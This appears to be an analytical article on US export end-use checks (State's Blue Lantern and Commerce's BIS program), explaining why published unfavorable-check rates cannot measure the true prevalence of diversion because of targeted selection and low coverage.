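# What unfavorable end-use check rates reveal about undetected diversion

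## How US end-use checks work

An end-use check is an inquiry, usually with a visit, into whether a foreign party to a US export is genuine and uses the goods as the United States authorized. US officials carry out roughly two thousand checks a year, on goods from rifles to semiconductors, and the responsible departments publish some of the results. In fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025, the State Department closed more than 350 checks on arms exports and rated 27 percent of them "unfavorable", according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the department's annual report.

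The share of American arms exports that end up in the wrong hands could be far below the 27 percent unfavorable rate, though that rate alone doesn't rule out a higher share. State picks cases that look risky, so the checked exports are probably worse than the rest. Some checks take place before any goods have left the United States and could be diverted. A foreign company can also earn an unfavorable rating by refusing to answer questions, whether or not it has something to hide. But checks can also miss diversion, since an inspector can find a warehouse in order a month before its owner sells the contents.

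Diversion is the movement of exported goods to a user, place or purpose that the US government did not authorize. In 2023, for example, an assassin killed an Ecuadorian presidential candidate with an American gun that had been legally exported to Peru, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). Diversion can also be planned from the start. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*.

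Prevalence is the share of items in a defined population that are diverted, whether or not anyone detects the diversion. If the population has N items and D of them are diverted, prevalence is D/N. The unfavorable rate is U/n, where n is the number of checks that officials closed in a period and U is the number they rated unfavorable. The State Department publishes enough to work out U and n, but it has no count of D.

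The prevalence of diversion depends on whether it is measured by license or by rifle. If one license in a hundred covers half of all exported rifles, and every rifle under that license is diverted while the rest are not, prevalence is 1 percent of licenses but 50 percent of rifles. Licenses also differ between agencies, since according to GAO the State Department allows only one end user on each license, while the Commerce Department may allow several.

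### The two programs

State and Commerce split responsibility for commercial exports. State controls items with an inherently military purpose and monitors them through a program called Blue Lantern. Commerce controls less sensitive goods, many of them "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does the checks for Commerce.

Blue Lantern dates from 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Obtains Data on Arms Export End-use Monitoring*, and Congress put end-use monitoring into law in 1996 as section 40A of the Arms Export Control Act. The U.S. Code (2020) requires a program that gives "reasonable assurance" that recipients obey US conditions on the use, transfer and security of defense articles, and that they use them for the purposes for which the United States provided them. As far as practicable,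 the program must follow standards for identifying high-risk exports. It must also cover articles that contain sensitive technology, that are especially easy to divert, or whose diversion could do serious damage.

Congress therefore asked for a program aimed at the worst risks. In Section 40A, it also required a yearly report to Congress, which is why public figures exist, but it did not ask for an estimate of how common diversion is. The unfavorable rate was not designed to be used as such an estimate.

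Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *End-use monitoring* provision, any export under the State Department's arms regulations can be monitored through Blue Lantern, which covers what companies sell. Few exports are checked; in fiscal 2020 the share was around 1 percent of licenses or license applications, according to the National Law Review. State's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls runs the program from Washington and relies mainly on embassy staff abroad. The Defense Department has a separate program, Golden Sentry, for weapons that the US government transfers to other governments, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Golden Sentry End-Use Monitoring Program* page.

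BIS works under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations, which are based on that act. Many goods under Commerce's control can be exported without a license, because the destination doesn't require one or an exception applies, and BIS can check those shipments too.

Commerce's program is much larger than State's. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, up from 1,089 in fiscal 2017. State started Blue Lantern checks on more than 390 export authorizations or requests in 82 countries. Export Control Officers, BIS staff stationed at US embassies and consulates, carried out about 88 percent of the Commerce checks. According to GAO, BIS had only 11 such positions in October 2024. If all 11 were filled for the whole year, each officer averaged nearly 150 checks, or about three a week, alongside other duties such as training foreign companies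 and dealing with host governments.

### Before and after shipment

Officials conduct a pre-license check before the government approves the export or the goods ship. They try to establish that the buyer exists and is fit to receive the item, and that the order is real. They conduct a post-shipment verification after delivery to find out whether the goods are where they should be and whether the recipient is using them as the license and regulations require. Blue Lantern also has a third type of check, conducted after State issues the license but before the goods leave.

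When a pre-license check is unfavorable, officials may have stopped a diversion, but they can't have found one in that transaction, because the goods are still in the United States. Only a check after shipment can reveal that goods have gone missing.

Of Commerce's 1,840 end-use checks in fiscal 2025, 1,786 were post-shipment verifications and only 54 were pre-license checks. State's mix has been different, at least for firearms. In the data GAO analyzed, most of State's 376 firearms checks in fiscal 2017 to 2019 included a pre-license check, either alone or with a later verification. The two departments' unfavorable rates are therefore not fully comparable, because pre-license checks are used to vet buyers and post-shipment verifications are used to look for goods.

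### One Commerce check, step by step

The fullest public account of the process is the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covers checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. It divides the process into five steps: targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting. The auditors pieced these steps together from interviews because BIS had no written procedure covering the whole process.

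In a hypothetical but typical case, a US company has shipped controlled electronic components to a distributor in a country from which such parts are often re-exported to Russia.

Export compliance specialists in BIS's Office of Enforcement Analysis start the process by searching shipping records, license records and intelligence reports for transactions that fit BIS's annual targeting strategy. They do much of this by hand, in spreadsheets, across millions of records. Our distributor might stand out because it is new to the trade, or because the shipping route makes little commercial sense. The specialist then asks the exporter or freight forwarder for documents such as the invoice and the bill of lading. BIS generally goes on to a post-shipment verification only if these documents don't resolve the doubt, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Lack of Defined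 Processes and Procedures Impede Efforts to Monitor End-Use Check* (2020). The transactions that officials travel to check have therefore usually been selected twice for signs of a problem.

The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both that a check is coming, so the distributor may have time to prepare. The person who will make the visit arranges it with the US embassy and the host government. BIS guidance allows 14 days from the request for a pre-license check and 60 days for a post-shipment verification. It is hard to tell whether staff meet those limits, because the bureau's case system has no field for the date of the visit. In its firearms audit, GAO could measure only how long records stayed open, which averaged 159 days for pre-license checks and 91 days for post-shipment verifications.

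An Export Control Officer usually makes the inspection. Where no officer covers the country, BIS can send a Sentinel team, a pair of special agents from the United States who spend about two weeks on visits, or ask a diplomat posted there for help. Diplomats often know the country better than the agents do but have less skill at investigating. Whoever visits our distributor will ask to see the components, or records of their sale, and will collect photographs and paperwork. BIS can also check an intermediary, such as a freight forwarder, but that check may confirm that the forwarder handed the goods on properly without establishing where they ended up.

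The inspector writes a trip report and recommends a rating. The specialist in Washington then has five days to enter the results, the recommended rating and any follow-up into the case system. A supervisor reviews the file, sets the final rating and closes the check. The rating can change until then, and the wait has sometimes been long. In its earlier audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found 27 checks that had recorded results but were still open, including two opened as far back as fiscal 2012.

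The supervisor often decides the final rating on little evidence. Of 157 checks that the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed for the 2026 audit, 111 had no shipping records or other supporting evidence in the case system. When the auditors asked, specialists could produce more documents for 79 of those, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the trip report. These proportions don't apply to Commerce checks in general, because the auditors reviewed every check with a bad rating and only 25 with a favorable one. The audit does show that a final rating can rest on little more than the inspector's summary.

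### What the ratings mean

Commerce uses three ratings. "Favorable" means the end user is complying with the license terms and the regulations. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of noncompliance, such as unauthorized use or diversion to another user or place. "Unverified" means the inspector couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate, couldn't be found, or couldn't account for the goods.

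The wording of the unfavorable rating has changed somewhat. In the 2020 audit, it meant that BIS did not consider the party a reliable recipient of American goods, which is a judgment about the company more than the shipment. Under either wording, the rating does not establish that diversion took place and is closer to a reason to investigate.

State uses "unfavorable" more broadly than Commerce does. Its fiscal 2020 categories were favorable, unfavorable and "no action", which it used for cases that it closed temporarily because of logistical or other innocent obstacles. An unfavorable result could mean that officials found facts that contradicted the license application or that they could not verify facts. GAO lists Commerce's three ratings for both departments, but its own breakdown of State's firearms checks counts refusals to cooperate among the common reasons for an unfavorable result.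 The broader definition fits State's published figures.

In one case in the 2026 Commerce audit, a company that was supposed to be the final recipient of a shipment to Hong Kong did not respond to the request for a check and had no premises there. Commerce rated the check unverified. State's reasons for an unfavorable rating include failure to confirm that a foreign party exists, so the same case would have raised State's unfavorable rate but left Commerce's unchanged.

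### After a bad result

In the fifth step, reporting, the specialist acts on the final rating. A favorable check requires no further action. If the check is unfavorable, the specialist adds the parties to the Office of Enforcement Analysis's watch list and opens an investigative lead, a preliminary inquiry that may become a civil or criminal case. If the check is unverified, the specialist adds the parties to the same watch list and may nominate them for the Unverified List.

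The watch list is internal, and a party on it gets closer screening when its name appears on a later license application. The Unverified List is public. eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)* allows BIS to add a foreign party when it cannot complete a check satisfactorily for reasons outside the US government's control, such as a host government's failure to cooperate. A company can therefore be listed through no fault of its own. Exporters cannot use license exceptions to ship to a listed party. For goods that need no license, they must first get a signed statement in which the party declares the end use and agrees to cooperate with checks. BIS normally removes a party after completing a check and verifying it. In April 2025 BIS added 18 parties, including six in Finland and five in China, and removed five others, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's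 *Exports Restricted to 18 Entities Added to Unverified List*.

Specialists skipped some of these steps. Among the Russia and Belarus checks, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found no investigative lead for 7 of the 38 unfavorable results. Of the 94 unverified results, 15 had not led to a watch-list entry, and another 19 led to one only after the auditors asked. One entry took 706 days. BIS attributed the watch-list delays to its workload at the height of the new sanctions. Nomination to the Unverified List is discretionary, and only 8 of the 94 checks led to a listing.

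State has similar tools. After an unfavorable Blue Lantern check, it can deny an application or return it without action, remove a party from a license, update its own watch list of about 295,000 entities, or refer the case to its compliance office. Both departments also use their watch lists to choose future checks, so an unfavorable result makes another check on the same party more likely. The exports that officials check in a given year therefore depend partly on the results of earlier checks.

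## What the published rates count

In fiscal 2022 the State Department closed 226 Blue Lantern checks and rated 67 of them (30 percent) unfavorable. It documented no actual or potential diversion in any of them, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. Officials found three cases in which someone had re-exported or passed on American goods without permission, but State counts these separately. The department evidently defines diversion more narrowly than most people, who would include such cases.

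The detected diversion rate is F/n, where n is the number of closed checks and F is the number in which officials found that goods had gone to an unauthorized user, place or purpose. If officials rate every such case unfavorable, F can't exceed U, the number of unfavorable results, so the unfavorable rate U/n is a ceiling on the detected diversion rate. Neither rate measures the prevalence of diversion. In 2022 the unfavorable rate was 30 percent. The detected diversion rate was 1.3 percent if the three unauthorized transfers count as diversion, and zero as State uses the term.

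### Blue Lantern results since fiscal 2018

The figures below come from summaries of State's annual reports by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

| Fiscal year | Checks started | Checks closed | Unfavorable results | Unfavorable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 466 | 585 | about 170 | 29% |
| 2019 | 187 | 181 | 80 or 101 | 44% or 56% |
| 2020 | 272 | 181 | 43 | 24% |
| 2021 | 281 | 256 | 77 | 30% |
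| 2022 | 305 | 226 | 67 | 30% |
| 2024 | 292 | 341 | 123 | 36% |
| 2025 | more than 390 | more than 350 | about 95 | 27% |

For 2018, 2020 and 2025, the number of unfavorable results is calculated from the percentage. Fiscal 2023 is missing because the firm's summary for 2024, unlike the others, omits the previous year's figures.

The 2019 row has two values because the firm contradicts itself. It first puts the share of unfavorable results at more than 40 percent, then reports 101 unfavorable results out of 181, which is 56 percent. Someone may have swapped the favorable and unfavorable counts, in which case 80 checks were unfavorable and the rate was 44 percent. Either value would be the highest in the series.

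State also changed its counting method in fiscal 2019, according to a 2023 GAO audit. The department now counts only the license applications that bear directly on a check. Before that, it counted every application that the findings could affect indirectly, so one favorable visit to a company with ten pending applications might have added ten favorable results. State said the old method could include irrelevant cases and give false assurance. The 29 percent for 2018 might therefore have been higher under the new method, and part of the drop from 585 closed checks to 181 may be due to the change in counting.

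State often closes checks that it started in an earlier year. In 2024 it closed 49 more checks than it started, so some must have been older cases. If checks on uncooperative companies take longer to close, clearing a backlog could raise that year's unfavorable rate even if buyers were no worse than usual.

Rates seem to have been lower in the early 2000s. The Federation of American Scientists put the totals for that period at 400 to 600 checks a year, with roughly 50 to 100 unfavorable, or at most about 25 percent. The increase since then could reflect worse buyers, better selection of suspicious cases, or the new way of counting, and the totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

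### Why State rates checks unfavorable

State also reports the leading causes of unfavorable results. A dash means that the firm's summaries give no number for that cause.

| Cause | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to cooperate | 68 | 4 | 5 | 29 | 25 | 32 | 55 |
| Derogatory information or unreliable party | 52 | 40 | 21 | 47 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
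| Order or receipt of goods unconfirmed | 54 | 13 | 6 | 7 | – | 10 | 20 |
| Party not on the license | 12 | 22 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 22 | – |
| Party's existence unconfirmed | 3 | 1 | – | – | – | 1 | 9 |
| Insecure storage | 7 | 1 | 3 | 8 | – | 11 | 5 |
| Unauthorized re-export or retransfer | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | – |
| Total of listed causes | 199 | 86 | 47 | 106 | 61 | 107 | 118 |

The causes listed for 2025 add up to 118, but there were only about 95 unfavorable cases (27 percent of about 350 closed checks), so one case can evidently have several causes. The 2021 figures confirm this, with 106 causes for 77 unfavorable cases, an exact count given by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In 2022 and 2024 there are fewer listed causes than unfavorable cases, so those lists must be incomplete.

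Refusal to cooperate was a factor in 55 of the roughly 95 unfavorable cases in 2025, or nearly 60 percent. Excluding those cases leaves about 40, around 11 percent of the checks that State closed. Refusals rose from 32 to 55 between 2024 and 2025, while the overall unfavorable rate fell from 36 to 27 percent. A company may refuse because it has sold the goods to someone else, but it may also resent the inspection or want to protect secrets from competitors.

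Derogatory information is anything that counts against a foreign party, and it can be serious without involving diversion. For example, according to the Federation of American Scientists, officials checked a request in 2004 to export pistols to Central America and found that the supposed end user was a front company set up by a gun retailer under investigation for breaking local gun laws. The State Department denied the license. The check worked, but there was no diversion to count because the pistols never left the United States.

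The 20 cases in which officials couldn't confirm an order or receipt come closer to showing that goods went missing, but they mix two problems. If a buyer knows nothing of an order, someone may have used its name, and a check before shipment can catch that in time. It is more worrying when a buyer can't show that it received the goods. Even if all 20 cases were diversions, they would amount to about 6 percent of closed checks.

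The remaining 2025 causes are also ambiguous. If officials can't confirm that a company exists, the exporter may have already supplied a front company or may only have been about to. Insecure storage makes theft easier but doesn't mean that a theft has occurred. Incomplete or inaccurate information in a license application can also be grounds for an unfavorable result, according to a State Department Office of Inspector General audit of exports to China.

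Unauthorized re-exports and retransfers are the only listed cause that is clearly diversion. For the six years before 2025 that have figures, the summaries list 21 cases against 1,770 closed checks, or 1.2 percent. Nearly a third of checks in that period were unfavorable. The 2025 list of leading causes omits the category.

This 1.2 percent is a poor estimate of the share of delivered goods that were diverted, because the 1,770 checks include some that took place before anything was shipped. If only a third of the 1,770 took place after delivery, the 21 cases would be 3.6 percent of the checks that could have found a diversion. Some cases under the other headings may also have involved diversion that officials suspected but couldn't establish.

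The Federation of American Scientists used a freedom-of-information request to get a list of 191 unfavorable results from fiscal 2002 to 2004, with the country and type of goods for each. Three of the 2003 cases involved F-16 fighter jet parts and Pakistan. Even with these details, the federation couldn't tell whether officials had stopped illegal exports before shipment or had confirmed violations afterward.

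State refers few unfavorable results to its own compliance office. In fiscal 2022 it referred seven of the 67, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. In 2019 it referred eight and recommended that licensing staff deny, return, or remove a party from more than 130 license applications. State mostly uses the rating to decide whom Americans may sell to, and it can do that without proving that anyone broke the law.

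### Regional rates and small numbers

The unfavorable rates for individual regions swing much more than the total. They are percentages of the checks that State closed in each region.

| Region | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 32 | 16.7 | 23.0 | 38 | 31.0 | 41.4 | 22 |
| East Asia and the Pacific | 5 | 58.8 | 34.0 | 17 | 30.8 | 36.2 | 23 |
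| North Africa and the Middle East | 46 | 47.1 | 11.8 | 38 | 33.3 | 55.3 | 33 |
| South and Central Asia | 81 | 25 | 44.4 | 30 or 17 | 50 | 16.7 | 50 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 41 | 93.3 | 33 | 50 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Western Hemisphere | 32 | 8.3 | 22.2 | 13 | 0 | 14.3 | 17 |

The unfavorable rate in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7 percent in 2024 to 50 percent in 2025. The 2024 rate is equivalent to one unfavorable result in six, and State started about six checks there that year, judging by the 2 percent share that Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report, so one more unfavorable result would have doubled the rate. The count is rough because the regional shares for 2024 add up to only 72 percent.

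Suppose State closes six cases a year in a region, and each case has the same 30 percent chance of being unfavorable every year. State would then report at most one unfavorable result in 42 percent of years and three or more in 26 percent. The rate could easily jump from 17 to 50 percent with no change in the region's buyers. State did more in South and Central Asia in 2025, starting about 16 checks. With 16 cases and the same 30 percent chance, half or more would be unfavorable in only about 7 percent of years, so something may have changed, but the evidence is weak.

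Europe is different because State does far more checks there. It started about 100 in 2024 and about 145 in 2025, and the unfavorable rate fell from 41.4 to 22 percent. With samples that size, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) is about 6 percentage points. The fall was about three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. European buyers may have become more reliable, or State may have picked less suspicious ones to check. State may also have closed a batch of difficult old cases in 2024.

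Most of the checks counted in sub-Saharan Africa's 2019 unfavorable rate must have dated from earlier years, when State was much more active there. The rate was 93.3 percent, which requires at least 15 closed checks, 14 of them unfavorable, but State started only about three checks on the continent that year.

The regional numbers also contain at least one discrepancy. For South and Central Asia in 2021, the firm first reported 30 percent, then 17 percent in its summary for fiscal 2022. East Asia's rate for 2021 was also 17 percent, so the second figure may be a copying error.

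### Commerce's Russia-related checks

Commerce does not regularly publish ratings, but its Office of Inspector General obtained and published some. BIS's case system held 2,988 checks for fiscal 2022 and 2023, and the auditors published ratings only for the 676 that BIS had marked as relating mainly to Russia and Belarus.

| Fiscal year | Favorable | Unfavorable | Unverified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
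| 2022 | 143 | 2 | 29 | 174 |
| 2023 | 401 | 36 | 65 | 502 |
| Both years | 544 (80.5%) | 38 (5.6%) | 94 (13.9%) | 676 |

The unfavorable rate for the two years combined is 5.6 percent. Excluding from the denominator the 94 unverified checks, which inspectors couldn't complete, raises the rate to 6.5 percent. Counting them as unfavorable raises it to 19.5 percent (132 of 676).

BIS cited the last of these figures in its written response to the audit as evidence that the checks work. It wrote that almost 20 percent of the checks were "non-favorable", which it defined as unfavorable or unverified. The inspector general's office summarized the response and wrote that nearly 20 percent had "unfavorable outcomes". A reader who sees only the summary would think that inspectors found signs of noncompliance in about three and a half times as many checks as they did.

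The combined figure also doesn't show how the results changed from 2022 to 2023. The non-favorable share rose only from 17.8 to 20.1 percent, but the unfavorable share rose from 1.1 to 7.2 percent while the unverified share fell from 16.7 to 12.9 percent. Inspectors may have encountered more violations in 2023, or they may have become better at documenting violations that they would earlier have left unverified. The size of the increase in the unfavorable share is uncertain because there were only two unfavorable results in 2022.

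It is too early to know how many of the 38 unfavorable results will lead to a finding that someone broke the law. During the audit period, BIS opened 290 cases relating to Russian or Belarusian exports, from end-use checks and other sources, and only seven had closed. The auditors noted that an investigation generally takes four to five years.

### Comparing State with Commerce

State's 27 percent for 2025 is almost five times Commerce's 5.6 percent for the Russia-related checks, but much of the gap comes from how the two agencies define "unfavorable." If Commerce counted all its unverified checks as unfavorable, its rate would be 19.5 percent. That is probably too high for a fair comparison, because State closes some unfinished checks as "no action" when the obstacle was innocent. State rarely does so, though, and only four of the 256 checks it closed in fiscal 2021 ended that way, according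 to GAO.

State's figures can also be roughly converted to Commerce's definition. In 2025, 29 of State's unfavorable cases involved derogatory information and five involved insecure storage. Depending on how many overlap, that makes 29 to 34 cases, or 8 to 10 percent of closed checks. Commerce would probably have rated most of the others unverified, since they involved refusals or facts that officials couldn't confirm. The conversion brings State's rate much closer to 5.6 percent, but it assumes that State's list omits no important cause and that Commerce would treat derogatory information as a sign of noncompliance.

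The remaining difference wouldn't show which department's exports are safer. State's cases came from around the world and included checks before shipment, while the 676 Commerce checks concerned one risk, the movement of goods to Russia and Belarus through other countries.

GAO warned against directly comparing State's and Commerce's rates for firearms, even though Commerce took over control of many of them from State in March 2020. It found that 73 percent of State's 376 firearms checks in fiscal 2017 to 2019 were favorable, against 92 percent of Commerce's 310 in fiscal 2021 to 2023. State's data included fully automatic weapons that stayed under its control, Commerce's data included items it already controlled, and GAO couldn't separate either group from the guns that were transferred. Most of Commerce's checks also took place only after shipment, unlike State's.

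A later figure shows how easily the comparison can change. In fiscal 2022, State closed 36 checks on the firearms it still controlled and rated three of them unfavorable, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter. That 8 percent rate matched Commerce's share of unfavorable and unverified results, but one more unfavorable result would have raised State's rate to 11 percent.

### What Commerce leaves unpublished

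In its annual report for fiscal 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists 1,840 completed end-use checks, 54 before shipment and 1,786 after. It doesn't give their ratings, so readers can't calculate an unfavorable rate from the report. The bureau also publishes other enforcement totals, including 455 warning letters, 705 detentions of goods and 232 seizures, but doesn't say how many of these began with an end-use check.

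The *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025), which amends the Export Control Reform Act, requires Commerce to report some results to Congress. If Congress provides the money, Commerce must send the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee an annual report with the date, location and result of end-use checks. The law took effect on August 19, 2025, and the first report was due by August 19, 2026. It is unclear whether Commerce has submitted it.

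The report will cover only a small part of Commerce's work. The law covers foreign companies that are in a country subject to a US arms embargo, such as China, and are on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, two public lists of parties that face extra export restrictions. Commerce may have few licensed shipments to such companies to check. BIS says it granted only 16 new licenses for companies on the Entity List in the last three quarters of 2025.

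The public won't normally see the results either. The law exempts everything in the report from public disclosure except aggregate statistics on license applications, and those need not include totals for end-use checks. A full committee can release confidential information if it decides that withholding it is "contrary to the national interest", according to the law firm Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025). Akin also notes that the committees could already request all of this information, though under the law they no longer have to ask for it.

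Even the committees may get an incomplete count, because Commerce must leave out information that could jeopardize an ongoing investigation. An unfavorable check is supposed to open an investigative lead, so the omitted results are more likely to be unfavorable than the reported ones. An unfavorable rate calculated from the report could therefore be too low even for the few companies it covers.

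## Targeted selection and the exports nobody checked

Even if Commerce published the rating of every check, readers would still learn only about the exports that officials chose to check. The overall prevalence of diversion depends on the others too:

P = c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₀

The prevalence of diversion among all exports in a population is P = cp₁ + (1 − c)p₀, where c is the share of exports that officials check, p₁ is the prevalence among checked exports, and p₀ is the prevalence among unchecked ones. This identity holds however officials choose which exports to check. But checks produce evidence only about p₁, while p₀ gets nearly all the weight because c is tiny.

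To isolate the selection problem, suppose that inspectors never make mistakes and rate a check unfavorable exactly when someone has diverted the goods. The unfavorable rate then equals p₁. In practice, unfavorable ratings cover much more than diversion, but the selection problem would remain even if they didn't.

### Coverage in China and Hong Kong

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives the number of exports to China and Hong Kong and how many of them BIS selected for post-shipment verification.

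| Fiscal year | Verifications selected | Exports (millions) | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 | about 10,300 |
| All five years | 642 | 9.35 | about 14,600 |

Over the five years, BIS selected 0.0069 percent of the exports for verification but checked slightly fewer because 23 of the 642 verifications never took place.

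Suppose officials had completed all 642 checks and found diversion in 20 percent of them. If none of the unchecked exports were diverted, the overall prevalence of diversion would be 0.0014 percent. If all of them were, it would be more than 99.99 percent. These bounds are the lowest and highest prevalence consistent with the data, and narrowing them requires further assumptions. Even if all 642 checks had found no diversion, the upper bound would fall only to 99.993 percent.

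The denominator is open to criticism because it includes every export to China and Hong Kong. When the auditors used total exports as a yardstick in their audit of Russia-related checks, BIS objected that most US exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, don't pose enough risk to justify a check. This objection is fair as a defense of BIS's effort, but it barely changes the bounds. If only one in a hundred exports to China and Hong Kong were of any concern, the 642 verifications would cover 0.69 percent of them, and the upper bound would still be above 99 percent.

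Coverage is higher for firearms. State's checks in fiscal 2017 to 2019 equaled 1.2 percent of the license applications it decided, according to GAO, and Commerce's in fiscal 2021 to 2023 equaled 1.6 percent. The gap between the bounds equals the unchecked share, 1 − c, so it is still more than 98 percentage points. Officials would have to check about half of all exports to halve the gap.

### Targeting lift

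Any tighter conclusion needs an assumption about how the checked exports differ from the rest. One measure of that difference is targeting lift, L = p₁/P, where p₁ is the prevalence of diversion among checked exports and P is its prevalence among all exports. Dividing p₁ by the assumed lift gives the overall prevalence.

In fiscal 2012, State rated 20 percent of its Blue Lantern checks unfavorable, according to Export Law Blog. If 20 percent of the checked exports really were diversions, the overall prevalence would be 2 percent with a lift of 10 and 10 percent with a lift of 2. Random selection would produce a lift of 1 on average, and the overall prevalence would then be 20 percent. A lift below 1 would mean officials had picked safer exports than average. At 0.5, the overall prevalence would be 40 percent.

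Coverage limits how large the lift can be, but the upper limit is very high. With the China and Hong Kong numbers and a 20 percent unfavorable rate, any lift from 0.2 to about 14,600 is arithmetically possible.

No published figure gives the lift for either department. As Mark Jensen noted on the legal website JD Supra, State stresses in its annual reports that it looks for the transactions most at risk of diversion or misuse rather than choosing Blue Lantern cases at random. That suggests a lift above 1 but doesn't show how far above.

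The unfavorable rate can't settle the matter either, because it is the product of lift and prevalence (L × P) and can change with both. In 2012, for example, 27 percent of European checks were unfavorable, one of the highest rates of any region, although Europe's rate had historically been among the lowest. European buyers may have become less reliable that year, or State may have had better tips about them.

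Random checks alongside the targeted ones would provide the missing number. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes how the US Internal Revenue Service does this with tax returns. Its "operational" audits target returns that are likely to yield unpaid tax, while a separate research program audits a random sample, stratified by class of taxpayer, to estimate average noncompliance. Dividing the noncompliance rate in the operational audits by the rate in the random sample would give the agency's lift. State and Commerce publish no random sample, so the same calculation can't be done for their checks from public data.

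Without a random sample, researchers can try to correct for selection by using data on the whole population. *Estimation of the size of informal employment based on administrative records* (2019) tries to do so for Polish labor inspections. Inspectors do not choose companies at random, and their unadjusted results would put informal employment at almost 32 percent. The researchers therefore used social insurance data to describe the companies that inspectors could have visited. Someone with access to US export records could similarly compare checked and unchecked shipments by destination, product and buyer. This would correct for differences that appear in the records, but a specialist may have picked a shipment because of a tip that was not recorded there.

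### The argument for an upper limit

Someone who doesn't know the lift might still hope to use the unfavorable rate as a ceiling. Officials go looking for trouble, so surely diversion is rarer among the exports they passed over. The argument needs three premises:

1. The unfavorable rate is at least as high as the prevalence of diversion among the checked exports.
2. Diversion is at least as common among the checked exports as among the unchecked ones (p₁ ≥ p₀).
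3. Both groups together make up the population that the conclusion is about.

If p₁ is at least as large as p₀, replacing p₀ with p₁ in the identity cannot lower the total. The total becomes c × p₁ + (1 − c) × p₁, which equals p₁. So P is no higher than p₁, which by the first premise is no higher than the unfavorable rate.

The first premise, about the quality of the checks, holds if there are at least as many unfavorable results without diversion as there are diversions that inspectors miss. State's broad definition of "unfavorable" makes this condition easier to meet, because it includes many cases in which nothing went missing.

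The second premise is equivalent to a lift of at least 1. Officials don't have to be good at spotting diversion to meet it, since picking shipments at random would satisfy it on average. The premise fails only if their selection is worse than chance.

People can easily overlook the third premise, and the choice of population strongly affects the second. If the population is all US exports, soybeans included, diversion is almost certainly rarer in it than among the electronics shipments that BIS checks for links to Russia, so the second premise is safe. But the conclusion is then only that less than some percentage of all exports is diverted, which nobody doubted. A more useful population would be controlled electronics going to countries that re-export to Russia. Most of those shipments look somewhat alike, and whether diversion is more common among the checked ones than among the rest depends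 heavily on how specialists choose which to check.

### How Commerce's specialists choose

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General audited Russia-related checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023 and interviewed the eight specialists responsible for selecting them. It concluded that most did not know about or use the document containing BIS's annual targeting criteria. The finding is milder elsewhere in the audit, where most specialists "did not indicate" whether they used the document and one was unfamiliar with it. In either version, the auditors found little sign that the criteria guided the selection.

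The specialists' methods also differed. One searched for transactions that were 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Some checked whether the parties had violated export rules before, but others didn't describe doing so consistently. None carried out a risk assessment for their region or kept records of the analysis behind their choices. Some new specialists lacked the clearance to search certain export databases, so they worked from spreadsheets that more experienced colleagues had prepared.

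BIS had known about these problems for years. In a 2020 audit, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General spoke to six of the seven specialists then doing the job and found that how far back they searched ranged from one month to three years. For five targeting criteria that were easy to verify, it also found that specialists had recorded the right reason for opening a check no more than 66 percent of the time. BIS responded with guides that explained how to enter data but gave specialists little help in choosing shipments.

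These findings suggest that the lift is lower than it could be. Nobody can reconstruct it afterward, because the specialists left no record of which shipments they considered and rejected. But the findings don't show that the lift is below 1. A specialist who has never opened the targeting document can still notice that a new company is ordering far more chips than it could plausibly use. Specialists also told the auditors that other offices supplied the names of companies for intelligence-related checks. Even a disorganized search that uses this kind of information should usually do better than chance.

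The long search periods could raise or lower the lift. A search going back five years from fiscal 2023 reaches 2018, well before the United States imposed its strict controls on Russia in February 2022. Buyers had less reason then to route goods through third countries, so including those shipments may have diluted the sample. But goods that have been abroad for five years have had more time to disappear. The auditors did not publish ratings by the age of the shipment, which would have helped show which effect was larger.

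The second premise therefore seems plausible for these checks, but mainly because specialists probably have decent instincts. Outsiders would have better reason to believe it if BIS followed its criteria and kept records.

### Diverters who look ordinary

Diverters can learn what officials consider suspicious, which weakens both instinct and written criteria as ways of choosing which exports to check. BIS teaches exporters to recognize red flags, and a diverter can study the same guidance.

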